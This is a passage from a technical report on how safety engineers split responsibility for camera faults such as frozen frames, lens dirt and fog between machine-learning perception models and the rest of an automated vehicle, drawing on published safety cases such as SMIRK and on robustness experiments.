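Gaps tend to appear in the size and duration row. This table doesn't cover a picture that freezes for 0.2 seconds, so another entry has to, perhaps by requiring the tracker to tolerate two stale frames. Abbaspour and colleagues' GPS requirements had the same kind of gap.

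The detection row also has to account for normal operation. When the car waits at a red light, the scene may hardly change for a minute, and a monitor that looks for movement would wrongly report a frozen camera. Comparing exact pixel values works better, because random noise makes two live frames slightly different even if nothing in the scene moves.

### Contracts between the model and the rest of the system

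Software engineers have a more formal way to write down who depends on whom. An assume-guarantee contract consists of an assumption A about what a component will receive and a guarantee G about what it will then do:

A ⇒ G

The arrow means "if A holds, then G holds". For a pedestrian detector, A might be that each frame is less than 0.2 seconds old, visibility is at least 100 metres, and dirt covers at most 2% of the picture. G might be that the detector finds at least 99% of pedestrians within 40 metres.

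In logic, "if A, then G" is true whenever A is false. If the camera freezes, A is false, so the detector can miss every pedestrian and still satisfy its contract. The contract protects the pedestrian only if somebody else makes sure A holds or notices when it does not.

Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, add the missing half:

(A ⇒ G) ∧ (¬A ⇒ Alarm)

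An alarm must go off if the assumption fails. The team can check the guarantee before the product goes into use, but a monitor has to check the assumption during operation, because nobody knows in advance exactly what the environment will do.

They show how such a monitor can fail with a small program that calculates distance travelled from a list of GPS points. Each line contains a time, a latitude and a longitude. One version reads the list number by number, and another reads it line by line. In both versions, the monitor checks the values the program reads, for example that times never go backwards.

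Suppose the line breaks disappear from the list. The number-by-number version still works correctly. The line-by-line version treats the whole list as one line, reads the first point and ignores the rest, so it calculates the wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because the one point it receives is valid, and the program's input software discards the rest before the monitor can check it.

A car has the same problem when software puts a new timestamp on an old frame. Sokolsky and colleagues suggest adding a field at the end of the GPS list that gives the total number of points, so that a monitor can detect missing ones. The equivalent for a camera would be a counter that the image sensor itself writes into every frame.

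Contracts also help connect components. The camera's guarantee has to cover the detector's assumption, and the detector's guarantee has to cover the planner's assumption. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adds that the data must keep its meaning as it passes between them. Suppose the camera team guarantees that a frame is "fresh" because it arrived recently, while the detector team assumes it is "fresh" because the camera took it recently. Their contracts appear to match, but a delayed frame can meet the camera's guarantee and still violate the detector's assumption.

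The clauses of A are also a good check on the allocation table. Each clause is a condition that the model's developers have declined to handle, so it should have an entry that names an owner outside the model; otherwise nobody is responsible for that failure mode.

The guarantee is harder to establish for a model than for ordinary software. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which set bounds that should contain the perception software's real outputs over at least part of its environment. If the bounds hold, engineers can prove that the car will stay in its lane. But the software is too complex for anyone to prove that its outputs stay within the bounds, so this is tested on data instead. The guarantee therefore depends on those tests, and a type of fog missing from the test data could invalidate it.

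### Adding up the remaining risk

Once every failure mode has an entry, the engineers can estimate how much risk the whole division leaves. The expected number of dangerous errors per hour is:

R = Σ f (1 − c) e

For each failure mode, f is the number of episodes per hour, c is the share of episodes the system catches in time, and e is the chance that the model makes a dangerous error in an episode the system misses. Multiplying the three terms gives the risk from one failure mode, and Σ adds up the risks from all of them. The formula has the same structure as the fault tree, with multiplication for the AND gates and addition for the OR gate.

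The following values are invented to show how the calculation works:

| Failure mode | f | c | e | Dangerous errors per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image noise | 0.1 | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
| Frozen image | 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.0000005 |
| Lens dirt | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.00005 |
| Excluded fog | 0.001 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.00004 |
| **Total** | | | | **0.0001005** |

The total is about one dangerous error in 10,000 hours. Noise is by far the most common problem, and nothing in the system catches it, but it accounts for only a tenth of the risk because the model handles it well. Frozen images are extremely dangerous if the system misses them, but they are rare and the monitor catches nearly all of them, so they add very little to the total.

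Fog accounts for 40% of the total even though it is outside the permitted use. If nothing detected it, c would be zero and fog alone would cause 0.0008 dangerous errors per hour. The total would rise to 0.0008605, about 8.6 times the current figure, or roughly one dangerous error every 1,160 hours. A company that left excluded conditions out of the sum would calculate 0.0000605 whether or not the system detected fog.

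The formula also helps a team decide where to spend effort. With these numbers, halving the model's error rate in noise would reduce the total by 5%, while improving the fog monitor so that it catches 99% of episodes would reduce it by 32%, so the team would do better to work on the monitor.

Real values are much harder to get than invented ones. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) notes that estimating the failure rate of a reliable component takes large amounts of data, and that engineers must quantify the uncertainty when they have too little. In the frozen camera example, a monitor would have to catch 299 freezes in a row to support a claim of 99% detection with 95% confidence, since 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05. At one freeze in 10,000 hours, that would take about 3 million hours of driving. The team would therefore have to freeze the picture on purpose, and then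 argue that its artificial freezes resemble real ones.

The values of e must also be specific to each failure mode. If the team in the example pooled all the episodes that the system misses, it would find that the model makes a dangerous error in about 1 in 1,000 of them. This figure mostly measures performance in noise and does not show that the model fails four times out of five in fog.

In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) developed a method to avoid this kind of averaging. They divide the operating conditions into situations, such as rain at night with little wind, keep a separate guarantee for each one, and weight the guarantees by how often each situation is likely to occur. When they applied the method to an object detector trained on driving images, they found weaknesses and missing data in particular situations that a single overall failure rate had hidden.

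Their method also keeps track of how much evidence there is. For a guarantee that can be either met or broken, the uncertainty after n observations is normally:

u = 2 / (n + 2)

The uncertainty is 0.17 after ten observations in heavy fog and 0.002 after a thousand in clear weather. If it is unclear which situation the car is in, the method splits each new observation between the possible situations. Herd and colleagues have so far tested the method only on individual components. A complete allocation would need to combine the guarantees of several components, which they leave to future work.

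Even with good data, the formula leaves things out. It treats every episode that the system catches as harmless, but a car that responds by stopping suddenly on a motorway can cause a crash. It also doesn't count false alarms, so the easiest way to improve the result is to install a monitor that triggers constantly. Each e describes only one problem, but a dirty lens in fog could be much worse than either problem alone, and the dirt could also stop the monitor from detecting fog.

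### When backups fail together

In theory, redundancy makes missed detections much rarer. If a camera and a lidar each fail to detect a pedestrian with probability 0.001, and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

Suppose instead that 5% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a fault in a shared power supply or clock. The chance of a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. The other 95% are still independent, so the chance that both channels fail separately is (0.95 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0000009. The total is about 0.000051, which is 51 times the original estimate. Engineers call this a beta-factor model, where beta is the share of failures with a common cause.

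Nearly all the remaining risk comes from the shared cause, so a third sensor with the same weakness would only reduce the chance of total failure from 0.000051 to 0.000050. Giving the lidar its own power supply would probably be cheaper and more effective.

The 5% is also invented, and engineers rarely know the true value. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* recommends that they not assume independence and that they estimate correlation from experimental data where possible. In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues expect engineers to search for common causes throughout development and to use the findings in the safety requirements.

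The same caution applies to monitors. If the software that freezes the picture also runs the freeze detector, both may stop together. The value of 0.99 for c would come from tests in which the monitor was working, so it would be far too high for the kind of freeze that matters most, one that also stops the detector.

### Failures that nobody listed

One objection to this approach is that no list of failure modes is complete. Even if the entries are careful and the arithmetic is correct, the car may still crash because of something the team never considered. A detailed table might increase the risk by giving everyone false confidence.

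Larwood and colleagues state that their catalogue of failure modes is not meant to be exhaustive. Shahbeigi and Hawkins conclude that it is impractical to specify everything a learned component should do, partly because even a concept like "pedestrian" has no exact definition. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) states that experts who write an operational design domain (ODD) by hand often leave it incomplete. The range of a single condition may be obvious, but how conditions affect each other can be almost impossible to define beforehand.

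A safety case can expose this weakness. *The missing link* (2021) includes an explicit claim that the analysts have identified every hazardous misperception in a given type of situation. Mathematically, a drive without any of the listed misperceptions must have zero probability of ending in a crash caused by misperception. This is a very strong claim, and the paper acknowledges that supporting it may require fault trees and FMEA. But those methods produced the list, so they can hardly prove that it is complete.

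Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) propose that engineers record these doubts as "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. One example is that certain hazards have been left untreated. The engineers must then answer each defeater with further claims and evidence. This is sensible, but it helps only with doubts that somebody raises.

The best reply to the objection is to give unlisted failures an owner and a response too. The last entry in the table would cover any failure the others don't. Its owner might be the vehicle safety team, and its response might be for the car to slow down and stop safely if it can't account for its sensor readings. The team would also have to investigate each new failure found in service and add an entry for it.

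This works only if the car can detect a problem without identifying it. Some monitors can do that because they check effects instead of causes. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for a safety monitor has separate guards for the environment, the system's health and its behaviour. A guard on behaviour could stop a car that is heading for an obstacle detected by radar, regardless of why the camera missed it.

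Another approach is to define what is permitted and treat everything else as outside. Christensen and colleagues build an ODD from recorded operating conditions. Each recorded condition i contributes a value αᵢ(x) between 0 and 1 for how close a new condition x is to it, and the method combines them:

α(x) = 1 − Π (1 − αᵢ(x))

Here Π means multiplying the terms together. The new condition is inside the ODD if α(x) reaches a set threshold. An unfamiliar combination of weather and speed would fall outside the ODD even if nobody had thought to exclude it. The researchers tested the method on artificial data and an aviation example.

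It can only check the conditions it measures. If those are speed, altitude and weather, a car whose camera freezes on a clear day still counts as well inside the ODD, so the default response would never start and the car would continue as normal.

For this reason, the calculation also needs a line for the default entry. Suppose, again with invented values, that unlisted failures occur once in 1,000 hours, that general-purpose monitors catch half of them, and that the model makes a dangerous error in a fifth of the rest. Unlisted failures then add 0.001 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.0001 dangerous errors per hour, which doubles the total for the four listed conditions. Nobody can know these values in advance, but leaving the line out amounts to setting it to zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

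## How published safety cases and working engineers draw the line

Few safety cases for AI components are public, so outsiders rarely see how a real team divided responsibility for sensor failures. The most complete open example comes from a Swedish research project. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published the full safety case for the AI component of SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians, in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. They followed the AMLAS method and believe they were the first outside the team that invented it to apply it in full.

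SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real car. But they released the software, the test reports and about 185 gigabytes of images, so anyone can check how they divided responsibility for sensor failures and whether the tests support the division.

### How SMIRK divides the work

SMIRK uses a radar to detect objects in front of the car and a camera to decide whether they are pedestrians. In a workshop, the project's engineers identified two hazards. The car could fail to recognize a pedestrian, which carries a high risk of death, although the driver could still brake. It could also brake for something that is not a pedestrian. This "ghost braking" can be fatal too, and the driver has no real chance to counteract it.

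The engineers made the AI component responsible for preventing both. It must find pedestrians whenever the radar predicts a collision within four seconds, and it must reject input that does not resemble its training data. Its accuracy must be 93% within 80 metres, and it may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. It must meet these targets whatever the pedestrian's size, appearance or upright pose. None of these requirements concerns the condition of the camera.

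The ODD is deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road, a top speed of 70 km/h, no other traffic, at most one pedestrian, and clear daytime weather with the sun overhead. It also excludes airborne particles that could dirty the sensors. In the simulator, this exclusion holds by default, because dirt appears only if somebody programs it. That will change if the developers move SMIRK to physical demonstrators, as they plan to.

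SMIRK uses an anomaly detector to handle unfamiliar input. The detector is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a picture and then rebuilds it. It works well on pictures like those in its training data and badly on unfamiliar ones. SMIRK rejects a picture if the mean squared difference between the original and the rebuilt version is above 0.004.

### What happens when the camera fails

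SMIRK works through these steps in order:

1. The radar detects an object, and SMIRK calculates the time until the car would hit it.
2. If that is less than four seconds, SMIRK sends the latest camera picture to the pedestrian detector.
3. If the detector finds a pedestrian, the anomaly detector checks the picture.
4. A set of rules checks the result against common sense, for example that pedestrians do not fly.
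5. If the overall confidence is high enough, the car brakes.

Suppose mud covers the lens and the pedestrian detector finds nobody. The process ends at step 2, so the anomaly detector never receives the image and the car does not brake, even though its radar has detected an object less than four seconds away. Borg and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the order of the steps. The anomaly detector can only cancel braking, not start it, so it protects against ghost braking but not against a blinded camera missing a pedestrian.

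A picture frozen on an empty road has the same effect. If the frozen picture contains a pedestrian, the car may instead brake hard for a traffic cone, unless one of the rules catches the mismatch. The radar might pick up the cone, the detector would find the pedestrian in the old picture, and the anomaly detector would accept the picture because it resembles the training data.

If a picture is slightly damaged, the detector may still find the pedestrian, but the anomaly detector may then reject the picture and cancel the braking. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it treats that object as an anomaly from then on. The developers chose this policy because their ODD allows only one object at a time. At ten frames a second, a four-second warning gives SMIRK up to 40 pictures. If the first is corrupted and SMIRK rejects it, the car will not brake, even if the other 39 are perfect. A tracker would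 normally cover a fault that lasts only a tenth of a second.

The driver is the fallback in each of these cases except the cone. Under the safety case, the acceptable response to rejected input is to avoid emergency braking and leave the driver in control. This division of responsibility is fair for a driver-assistance system, since the driver is driving the whole time. But SMIRK works in the background without a display, so a driver who has come to rely on it gets no warning when the camera is blind.

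The safety case also includes the claim that SMIRK monitors erroneous inputs sufficiently, with the anomaly detector as support. That claim is too broad, because the detector only checks a picture after SMIRK has found a pedestrian in it.

An earlier version of the anomaly detector came closer to covering a blinded camera. It took the whole picture as input and showed promise in detecting nightfall and heavy fog. But it could not reject a cone or a cube, because such objects take up so little of the picture that they barely changed the reconstruction error. The developers switched to a crop around the object that the pedestrian detector had found. The new version rejected simple shapes much better, but it can run only when there is a detection to crop, so moving it to an earlier step would not help.

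SMIRK therefore needed two monitors, one for unfamiliar objects and one for poor-quality images, but ended up with only the first. Borg and colleagues expect future designs to combine several selections from the same image.

### What the tests measured

A separate company in the project tested the component on 208,884 simulated images that the developers had not used in training. The results below are for pedestrians and objects within 50 metres and show both the benefits and the drawbacks of the anomaly detector.

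Without the anomaly detector, the component produced 178 false detections and missed 165 pedestrians. With it, false detections fell to 21, but missed pedestrians rose to 2,927. (One published table gives 2,972, but the other figures add up only with 2,927.) The miss rate rose from 0.18% to 3.2%, still well below the permitted 7%. On these figures, the anomaly detector discarded nearly 18 correct detections for every false one it removed.

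That ratio makes the anomaly detector look worse than it is. Many of the "false" detections were badly drawn boxes around real pedestrians. The detector rejected every test shape, as intended, and without it the component also exceeded the limit on false detections.

Still, of the 2,762 misses the anomaly detector added over all distances, 2,546 were pictures of a male construction worker, the only man in that set of images. The training images contained two men and a woman in ordinary or business clothes. An anomaly detector flags unfamiliar input, including pedestrians in unfamiliar clothes, but the requirements make the component responsible for pedestrians whatever their appearance. On an earlier set of test images without the construction worker, the anomaly detector had added only about 20 misses.

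Whether the system passes also depends on which version of a requirement applies. The specification allows the component to miss a pedestrian more than once in up to 1% of five-frame sequences, while the test report allows 3%. The component alone failed in 0.13% of sequences, but with the anomaly detector it failed in 2.3%, which passes the test and breaks the written requirement. The two limits may differ only because of a drafting error, but the results show that a monitor can use up the margin by which the model alone met the requirement.

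The project then ran the complete system in the simulator. In 25 encounters with pedestrians, SMIRK braked every time and prevented 23 collisions. In the other two encounters, the pedestrian started only 15 or 20 metres from the car. SMIRK never braked for a pedestrian who wasn't there. None of these scenarios included a dirty, frozen or failing camera, so they can't confirm or contradict the interpretation of the steps above.

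AMLAS also requires a log of erroneous behaviour, where a sensor failure ought to appear if the team had considered it. SMIRK's log has three main entries, all of them errors that the networks make with a working camera. The pedestrian detector is less accurate when a pedestrian is only partly in the picture and when a child is far away. The anomaly detector is unreliable at close range, so SMIRK switches it off for objects within 10 metres.

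### Training on failures that nobody has listed

One of SMIRK's data requirements is that the images must include "a range of examples reflecting the effects of identified system failure modes". This seems inconsistent with an ODD that excludes dirt and bad weather.

Borg and colleagues probably inherited this requirement. They adapted many of their requirements from a system for detecting pedestrians at crossings, which Gauerhof, Hawkins and others described in 2020, and this one is not among the data requirements they say they added. They also removed the word "sufficient" from the borrowed requirements to make them more specific, but the remaining wording here, "a range of examples", sets no number.

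The requirement covers only "identified" failure modes, so a team that has identified none can satisfy it without a single picture. SMIRK's developers generated 4,928 scenarios with pedestrians, varying the person's appearance, speed, direction and distance. They describe no variation in the state of the camera. They borrowed the requirement, but they would also have needed to borrow or write a list of failures to apply it.

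In *Landscape of AI safety concerns*, Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues (2024) describe a track detector for a regional train, part of a research project on driverless trains. The detector is a neural network that marks every pixel of a camera picture as track or not track. They list the conditions it must withstand: sensor noise, difficult lighting, bad weather, partly hidden track, geometric distortion, and "external sensor factors" such as dust, droplets and lens defects.

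For each condition i, the team creates a dataset Dᵢ by altering real pictures, for example by changing their brightness. The network passes if its performance P reaches a threshold for every condition:

P(Dᵢ) ≥ vᵢ for all i

The separate thresholds prevent good results in rain from offsetting bad results with a damaged lens. Schnitzer and colleagues want each threshold to reflect how likely and how severe the condition is. They leave the values open because they are demonstrating a method, and they report no test results.

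Without values for severity, it is hard to tell which defects the network has to handle. "Lens defects" could mean a faint scratch, which the network might reasonably handle, or a crack that hides the track, which the surrounding system or the limits on declared use would have to cover.

Schnitzer and colleagues also acknowledge that it is hard to show the list of conditions is complete, so they add a search for unknown weaknesses, with its own dataset and threshold. A team could use this search to look for sensor failures too, but only those the team can represent as a set of altered pictures.

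### Handing work back to the system

In SMIRK, the engineers assigned the hazards to the AI component at the start and did not change the division afterwards. *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components* (Hawkins, 2025), written for the British standards body BSI, gives more room to change the division. It applies the specification to the same stop-sign detector that Paterson and colleagues use, with the same limits for missed signs and the same fog test.

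The new part is the system around the model. A pre-processing step first evens out the light in each picture and removes sensor noise. This step might also reject pictures that are too dark or noisy, or that show camera damage such as dead pixels. A rejection could then put the whole vehicle into a safe state. Unlike SMIRK's anomaly detector, this check runs before the model and doesn't depend on what it detects, so it could catch a blinded camera.

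Hawkins presents all of this as an option, though, and gives no values for "too dark" or "too noisy". The model's developers need those values because they determine the worst picture the model will receive. Without them, there could be a gap between two thresholds, as in Abbaspour and colleagues' GPS requirements.

According to Hawkins, ISO/PAS 8800 also requires the AI team to tell the vehicle's engineers when the AI meets its safety requirements for only part of the possible input. This gives the AI team a formal way to refer failures back to the system level. The fog test shows why this is necessary. The model is meant to spot stop signs in fog at least as well as a competent human driver, but it reached the required score only up to the 0.5 setting.

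If the "high" fog in the requirement turns out to be thicker than that, the team can improve the model or its data, change the design, or renegotiate its requirements, for example by limiting the vehicle to a certain level of fog. The last choice would turn a duty of the model into an exclusion. It would also require a fog monitor, which is not among the checks Hawkins suggests for the pre-processing step.

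The example draws its firmest line at hardware. It covers errors that arise from the model's own weaknesses and assumes that random hardware failures and faults in the computer that runs the model are handled elsewhere. This is a sensible way to keep an example short. But if camera software keeps resending an old frame, that is not a random hardware failure, and the software may not count as part of the computer that runs the model, so nobody might be responsible for the fault.

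Some duties have to be assigned to the system around the model because no model could fulfil them. The University of York's *Autonomous Capabilities and Trusted Intelligent Operations iN Space (ACTIONS)* project put a model on board a satellite to detect fires and alert emergency services on the ground. The alerts had to be accurate, truthful and timely. Better training can make an alert more accurate, but it can't bring the satellite over the fire sooner or speed up a slow radio link. Someone among the people who design and operate the satellites therefore has to be responsible for timeliness.

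### How long the system can cover for the model

*A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which responsibility depends on time. A car keeps itself in the middle of its lane on a US highway. A neural network finds the lane markings in each camera image, a tracker uses them to calculate the car's position, and a controller steers.

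The top requirement is that the probability of the car leaving its safe area must be below 10⁻⁸ per hour. Two limits for the perception software follow from this. Its estimate of the car's sideways position must not be wrong by more than 0.66 metres for more than 143 frames in a row. When the network finds no lane markings, the tracker may continue from earlier ones for at most 0.94 seconds.

The second limit clearly divides responsibility between the model and the system. The system covers short gaps in detection, and the model must not leave longer ones. A matching requirement limits the network to fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection, which fits a camera that takes 100 frames a second. At 31 metres per second, the car travels about 29 metres on old information in those 0.94 seconds. The requirement doesn't cover what the car should do after that.

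The time limit works when mud suddenly covers the lens, because the markings disappear and the timer starts as the tracker begins to extrapolate. A frozen picture never starts the timer, because the network finds the same clear lane markings in every frame and the tracker has no gap to fill. The tracker keeps reporting that the car is in the middle of the lane while the car drifts out of it.

Shahbeigi and colleagues also show how a requirement on the system becomes a number for the model. They define the chance of failure in one frame as the share of frames with a false or missed detection:

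p = (FP + FN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN) = 1 − accuracy

FP and FN are the numbers of false and missed detections, while TP and TN are the numbers of correct results with and without a lane marking. A run of 143 errors would practically never happen if errors in successive frames were independent, but whatever misled the network in one frame is usually still there in the next. The paper therefore assumes that one error makes the next more likely and calculates that p must stay below 0.027, an accuracy of at least 97.3%.

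But the case study finally requires an accuracy of only 88.9%, which allows about four times as many errors as the calculated value. According to the case study, this figure balances the calculated value against test results and "architectural mitigations", meaning protection from the rest of the system. The rest of the system has to make up the difference, but the case study names only one part that does so, the tracker. An allocation table would need an entry for every such part.

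They accept that no accuracy figure can deal with a cause that makes the network fail every time, such as a gap in its training data, and conclude that developers must eliminate such causes before release. Developers can do that for a gap in the data, but no work on the network before release can stop a camera from freezing two years later, which would also make the network fail on every frame.

### Recording what was left out

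The safety cases differ a good deal in how fully they justify exclusions. SMIRK's developers simply list dirt among the conditions outside the ODD. Schnitzer and colleagues treat an exclusion as a claim that needs defending. They give two reasons for not requiring the track detector to withstand adversarial attacks, in which somebody deliberately alters a picture to fool the network. The risk analysis found an attack of this kind on the train extremely unlikely, and researchers still disagree about whether hardening a network against such attacks is worthwhile.

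Under their method, the team must write this argument down, and a group with expertise in safety, AI and railways must approve it. That makes the exclusion much easier to challenge, because if attacks on trains became common, an engineer could find the assumption that no longer held. The same rule would suit excluding a sensor problem such as a dirty lens.

Shahbeigi and colleagues divide the operational design domain into smaller sets of conditions, such as a highway in sunshine or in rain, and require the network to perform in each. To limit the number of combinations, they leave out anything that doesn't affect the network. For example, road surface quality matters for finding lane markings, but air temperature may not.

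Temperature may make no difference to the network, but it can affect the camera. Shahbeigi and colleagues want engineers to label and document each condition they leave out. When engineers label a condition as irrelevant to the model, they should also check whether it affects anything that supplies the model with data.

The table below compares the four cases with enough published detail. "Unassigned" means the published text names no owner, though a real product might well have one.

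| Case | Model | Rest of the system | Excluded | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMIRK | Pedestrians of any size, appearance and upright pose | The anomaly detector rejects strange objects; the driver brakes if SMIRK does not | Dirt on the sensors, bad weather, darkness | Noticing a blinded or frozen camera |
| Traffic signs | Rain, glare, fog, partly hidden signs | Pre-processing may reject dark, noisy or damaged pictures and trigger a safe state | Random hardware failures and computer faults, left to other analyses | Detecting fog beyond the tested limit; a frozen picture |
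| Rail track | Noise, dust, droplets, lens defects, lighting, weather | No specific duty | Adversarial attacks | A dead or frozen camera; lens defects too large for the model |
| Lane centring | Road and weather conditions that affect the network | The tracker fills gaps of up to 0.94 seconds | Overtaking and other manoeuvres | Camera faults; the response after 0.94 seconds |

None of the four assigns responsibility for a sharp but outdated picture, probably because the teams described bad data by how it looks, such as dark, noisy, foggy or dirty. A frozen picture looks fine, so it would not appear on a list of visible defects.

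The four cases are a small sample, and they are not independent. Hawkins helped to write AMLAS, the traffic-sign example and the lane-centring study, and SMIRK follows AMLAS. Only the rail case uses a method of its own. All four are meant to demonstrate a method on one component, which is a good reason to leave out the rest of the vehicle. An engineer who used any of them as a template would have to add the frozen-camera failure, but this does not show that manufacturers forget it.

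Some companies plan to address both malfunctions and unsuitable surroundings. UDT's *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications* (2026), the outline of a conference talk by an engineer at the defence company Thales, describes an approach for ships' cameras that also draws on AMLAS. The approach uses a different hazard analysis method for each problem and adds health monitoring and watchdogs, which are timers that raise an alarm when a component stops responding. A watchdog would catch a dead camera but could miss one that keeps sending the same frame, because that camera is still responding. The outline reports no results.

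### What the engineers learned from working together

Finished documents leave out most of the debate that produced them. Borg and colleagues describe some of this debate from a two-year project with several Swedish companies, some of which had worked together on the subject since 2016. They stress that their account comes from joint work and regular meetings, not individual interviews. They warn that their own views may have influenced the lessons, though they asked the participants to check the result. Such an account can show that a problem occurs in practice but not how common it is.

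The problem most relevant to dividing responsibility was legal. The companies were very reluctant to put their names anywhere that might suggest liability, and Borg and colleagues report that legal discussions can completely stall a research project. To avoid this, they largely removed the record of which partner had contributed what. That was acceptable for a system that would never leave a simulator, but dividing responsibility requires a named owner for every failure. Companies that hesitate to sign their names to a simulated system may well resist signing for a camera fault that could kill someone. If a failure has no listed owner, the reason could then be a legal objection rather than an oversight by the engineers.

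The partners also had trouble with basic vocabulary. To score a detection, the testers divided the area where the network's box and the correct box overlapped by the total area the two boxes covered. A result below 0.5 counted as a false positive, even if the network had found a real pedestrian but drawn the box too small. Newcomers kept asking how detecting a real pedestrian could be a false positive.

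The safety engineers also used "false positive" for the car braking when there is no pedestrian, which is a hazard. The project eventually reserved "false positive" for the network and "ghost braking" for the car, and Borg and colleagues recommend that companies train their staff in such terms. Otherwise a model team can promise few false positives and a vehicle team can accept that promise, with each team meaning a different event.

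Choosing between trained networks caused a similar difficulty. Developers train many versions and need a formula to pick the best one. The formula sets how many missed pedestrians count as much as one false alarm, so choosing it is a decision about the whole car. Hawkins likewise wants the choice of network in the traffic-sign example to account for what the vehicle would do after missing a sign or detecting a false one. A model team that picks the formula alone makes part of the allocation of responsibility without recording it.

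The other teams largely agree on who should take part in these decisions. Schnitzer and colleagues want experts in safety, AI and railways to set the thresholds together, because a threshold for one component can give false confidence about the whole train. Shahbeigi and colleagues want machine learning engineers, safety experts and domain specialists to decide jointly which conditions matter. Neither group offers a rule that could replace these discussions.

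SMIRK's developers made such discussions more productive by holding two formal inspections, one of the system requirements and one of the data requirements. Reviewers first read the document alone, each from a perspective that matched their expertise, and then met to compare notes. The inspection of the system requirements led the team to add the robustness requirements on size and appearance.

The team also used the separate lists of problems to estimate how much work remained, with a technique called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals. In its simplest form, if one reviewer finds n₁ problems, another finds n₂, and m problems appear on both lists, the estimated total is:

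N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose two engineers separately list the ways a camera can fail. One finds 20, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The estimated total is 20 × 15 / 10 = 30. Together they have found 25, so about five are probably still missing. If only five had appeared on both lists, the estimate would have been 60, and their combined list of 30 would probably be only about half complete.

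This gives a team a rough figure for the failures nobody has listed, which is otherwise very hard to get. But the formula assumes that the reviewers work independently and that every problem is equally easy to find. If two people both think of camera faults as spoiled pictures, their lists will be very similar and the estimate of missing failures will be close to zero, even though both lists may omit a frozen frame. It would make sense to have somebody who works on camera software or vehicle networks write one of the lists, because late and repeated messages are an everyday problem in those fields.

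## Experiments on how much sensor failure a model can absorb

A team that makes the model responsible for handling grainy or dirty images needs tests to justify the limit it sets. Researchers run such tests by deliberately damaging sensor data and comparing the model's performance on the damaged and clean versions. Models tolerate a good deal of damage, sometimes even a camera that briefly freezes. But this tolerance can end abruptly, often with little warning in the accuracy scores.

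### Early tests on cameras

Ceccarelli and Secci turned their list of camera failures into 130 kinds of damaged image, including 25 levels of blur and 36 patterns of dirt. They fed these to six neural networks that detect cars. Four used a single camera, and two used a stereo pair in which only one camera failed. They scored each network by average precision, which combines missed and false detections.

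The single-camera detectors coped well with some failures and very badly with others:

| Failure | Average precision |
|---|---|
| None | 86–89% |
| Up to 500 dead pixels | At most 4 points lower |
| Dirt, average of 36 patterns | 84–88% |
| Raindrops, worst of 5 patterns | 21–41% |
| Uncorrected colour fringes, worst of 4 settings | 1–14% |

These results would not necessarily be predictable from looking at the pictures. At one level of blur, the cars were still recognisable to the eye, but no detector scored above 60%.

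The same researchers then simulated 17 of the failures in the camera of a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. They made 150 runs with each failure and 150 with clean images. The car had four collisions when the images were clean and five when one pixel was dead. The worst results came from black images, blur, noise, condensation and a broken lens. The driving model's developers had trained it on blurred and noisy images, so training a model on a type of damage does not guarantee that it will tolerate that damage at every level of severity.

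Some runs succeeded even with a completely black picture, because the car drove down a straight road and met no obstacle. A success rate can therefore make a model look more tolerant than it is. The 17 failures did not include a frozen picture.

Later networks lost less accuracy on damaged images. *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?* (2024) tested networks that name the main object in a photograph. Simulated snow reduced the accuracy of ResNet50, an older network, from 80% to 44%, and that of DINOv2, a newer one, from 84% to 67%.

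### Missing, frozen and late pictures

Many newer driving systems use an end-to-end model, a single network that turns sensor data directly into a planned path or steering commands. *Bridging Past and Future* (2025) tested one of these models with missing camera input. The share of its planned paths that led to a collision rose from 0.09% with all cameras to 0.22% with only the front camera and 1.83% with blank images.

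Even the last figure looks low, but the test used recorded drives, in which a bad plan never changes what happens next. Models without cameras can do surprisingly well in such tests. Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Before Fine-Tuning*, report that a model given only data on the car's own motion scored 65.5 out of 100 on a benchmark of recorded drives, compared with 91.2 for the best model with a camera.

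They also ran several end-to-end models in the CARLA driving simulator, where each decision affects what the cameras see next. They blacked out a random rectangle in every camera image. At severity 50 on the benchmark's scale, the share of routes with a collision rose by about 30 percentage points for models with only forward-facing cameras, while models with six cameras did no worse than without the blackout. At severity 80, every model failed.

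Collision rates stayed near normal when the researchers froze the camera images in random bursts of up to one or three seconds while the models kept receiving the car's current speed and position. This makes sense if the road ahead has not changed, because the model can estimate how far along it the car has moved. Speed and position would not reveal a pedestrian who stepped out during a freeze, and random bursts may seldom coincide with such an event.

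The cars were much less tolerant of old commands. When a model called SimLingo missed a 500-millisecond deadline, the car repeated its last command and collided on 80–90% of routes. *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network for Optimizing Latency-Accuracy Tradeoff in Autonomous Driving* (2026) found a similarly sharp limit for another driving model. The car completed at least 91% of routes with an added delay of up to 100 milliseconds, but at most 8% with an added delay of 200 milliseconds.

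The harm from stale data depends heavily on what the rest of the car does with it. A controller that corrects an old plan using the car's current position can compensate for a late image, while one that repeats an old steering command cannot. A robustness requirement that applies only to the model would not account for this difference.

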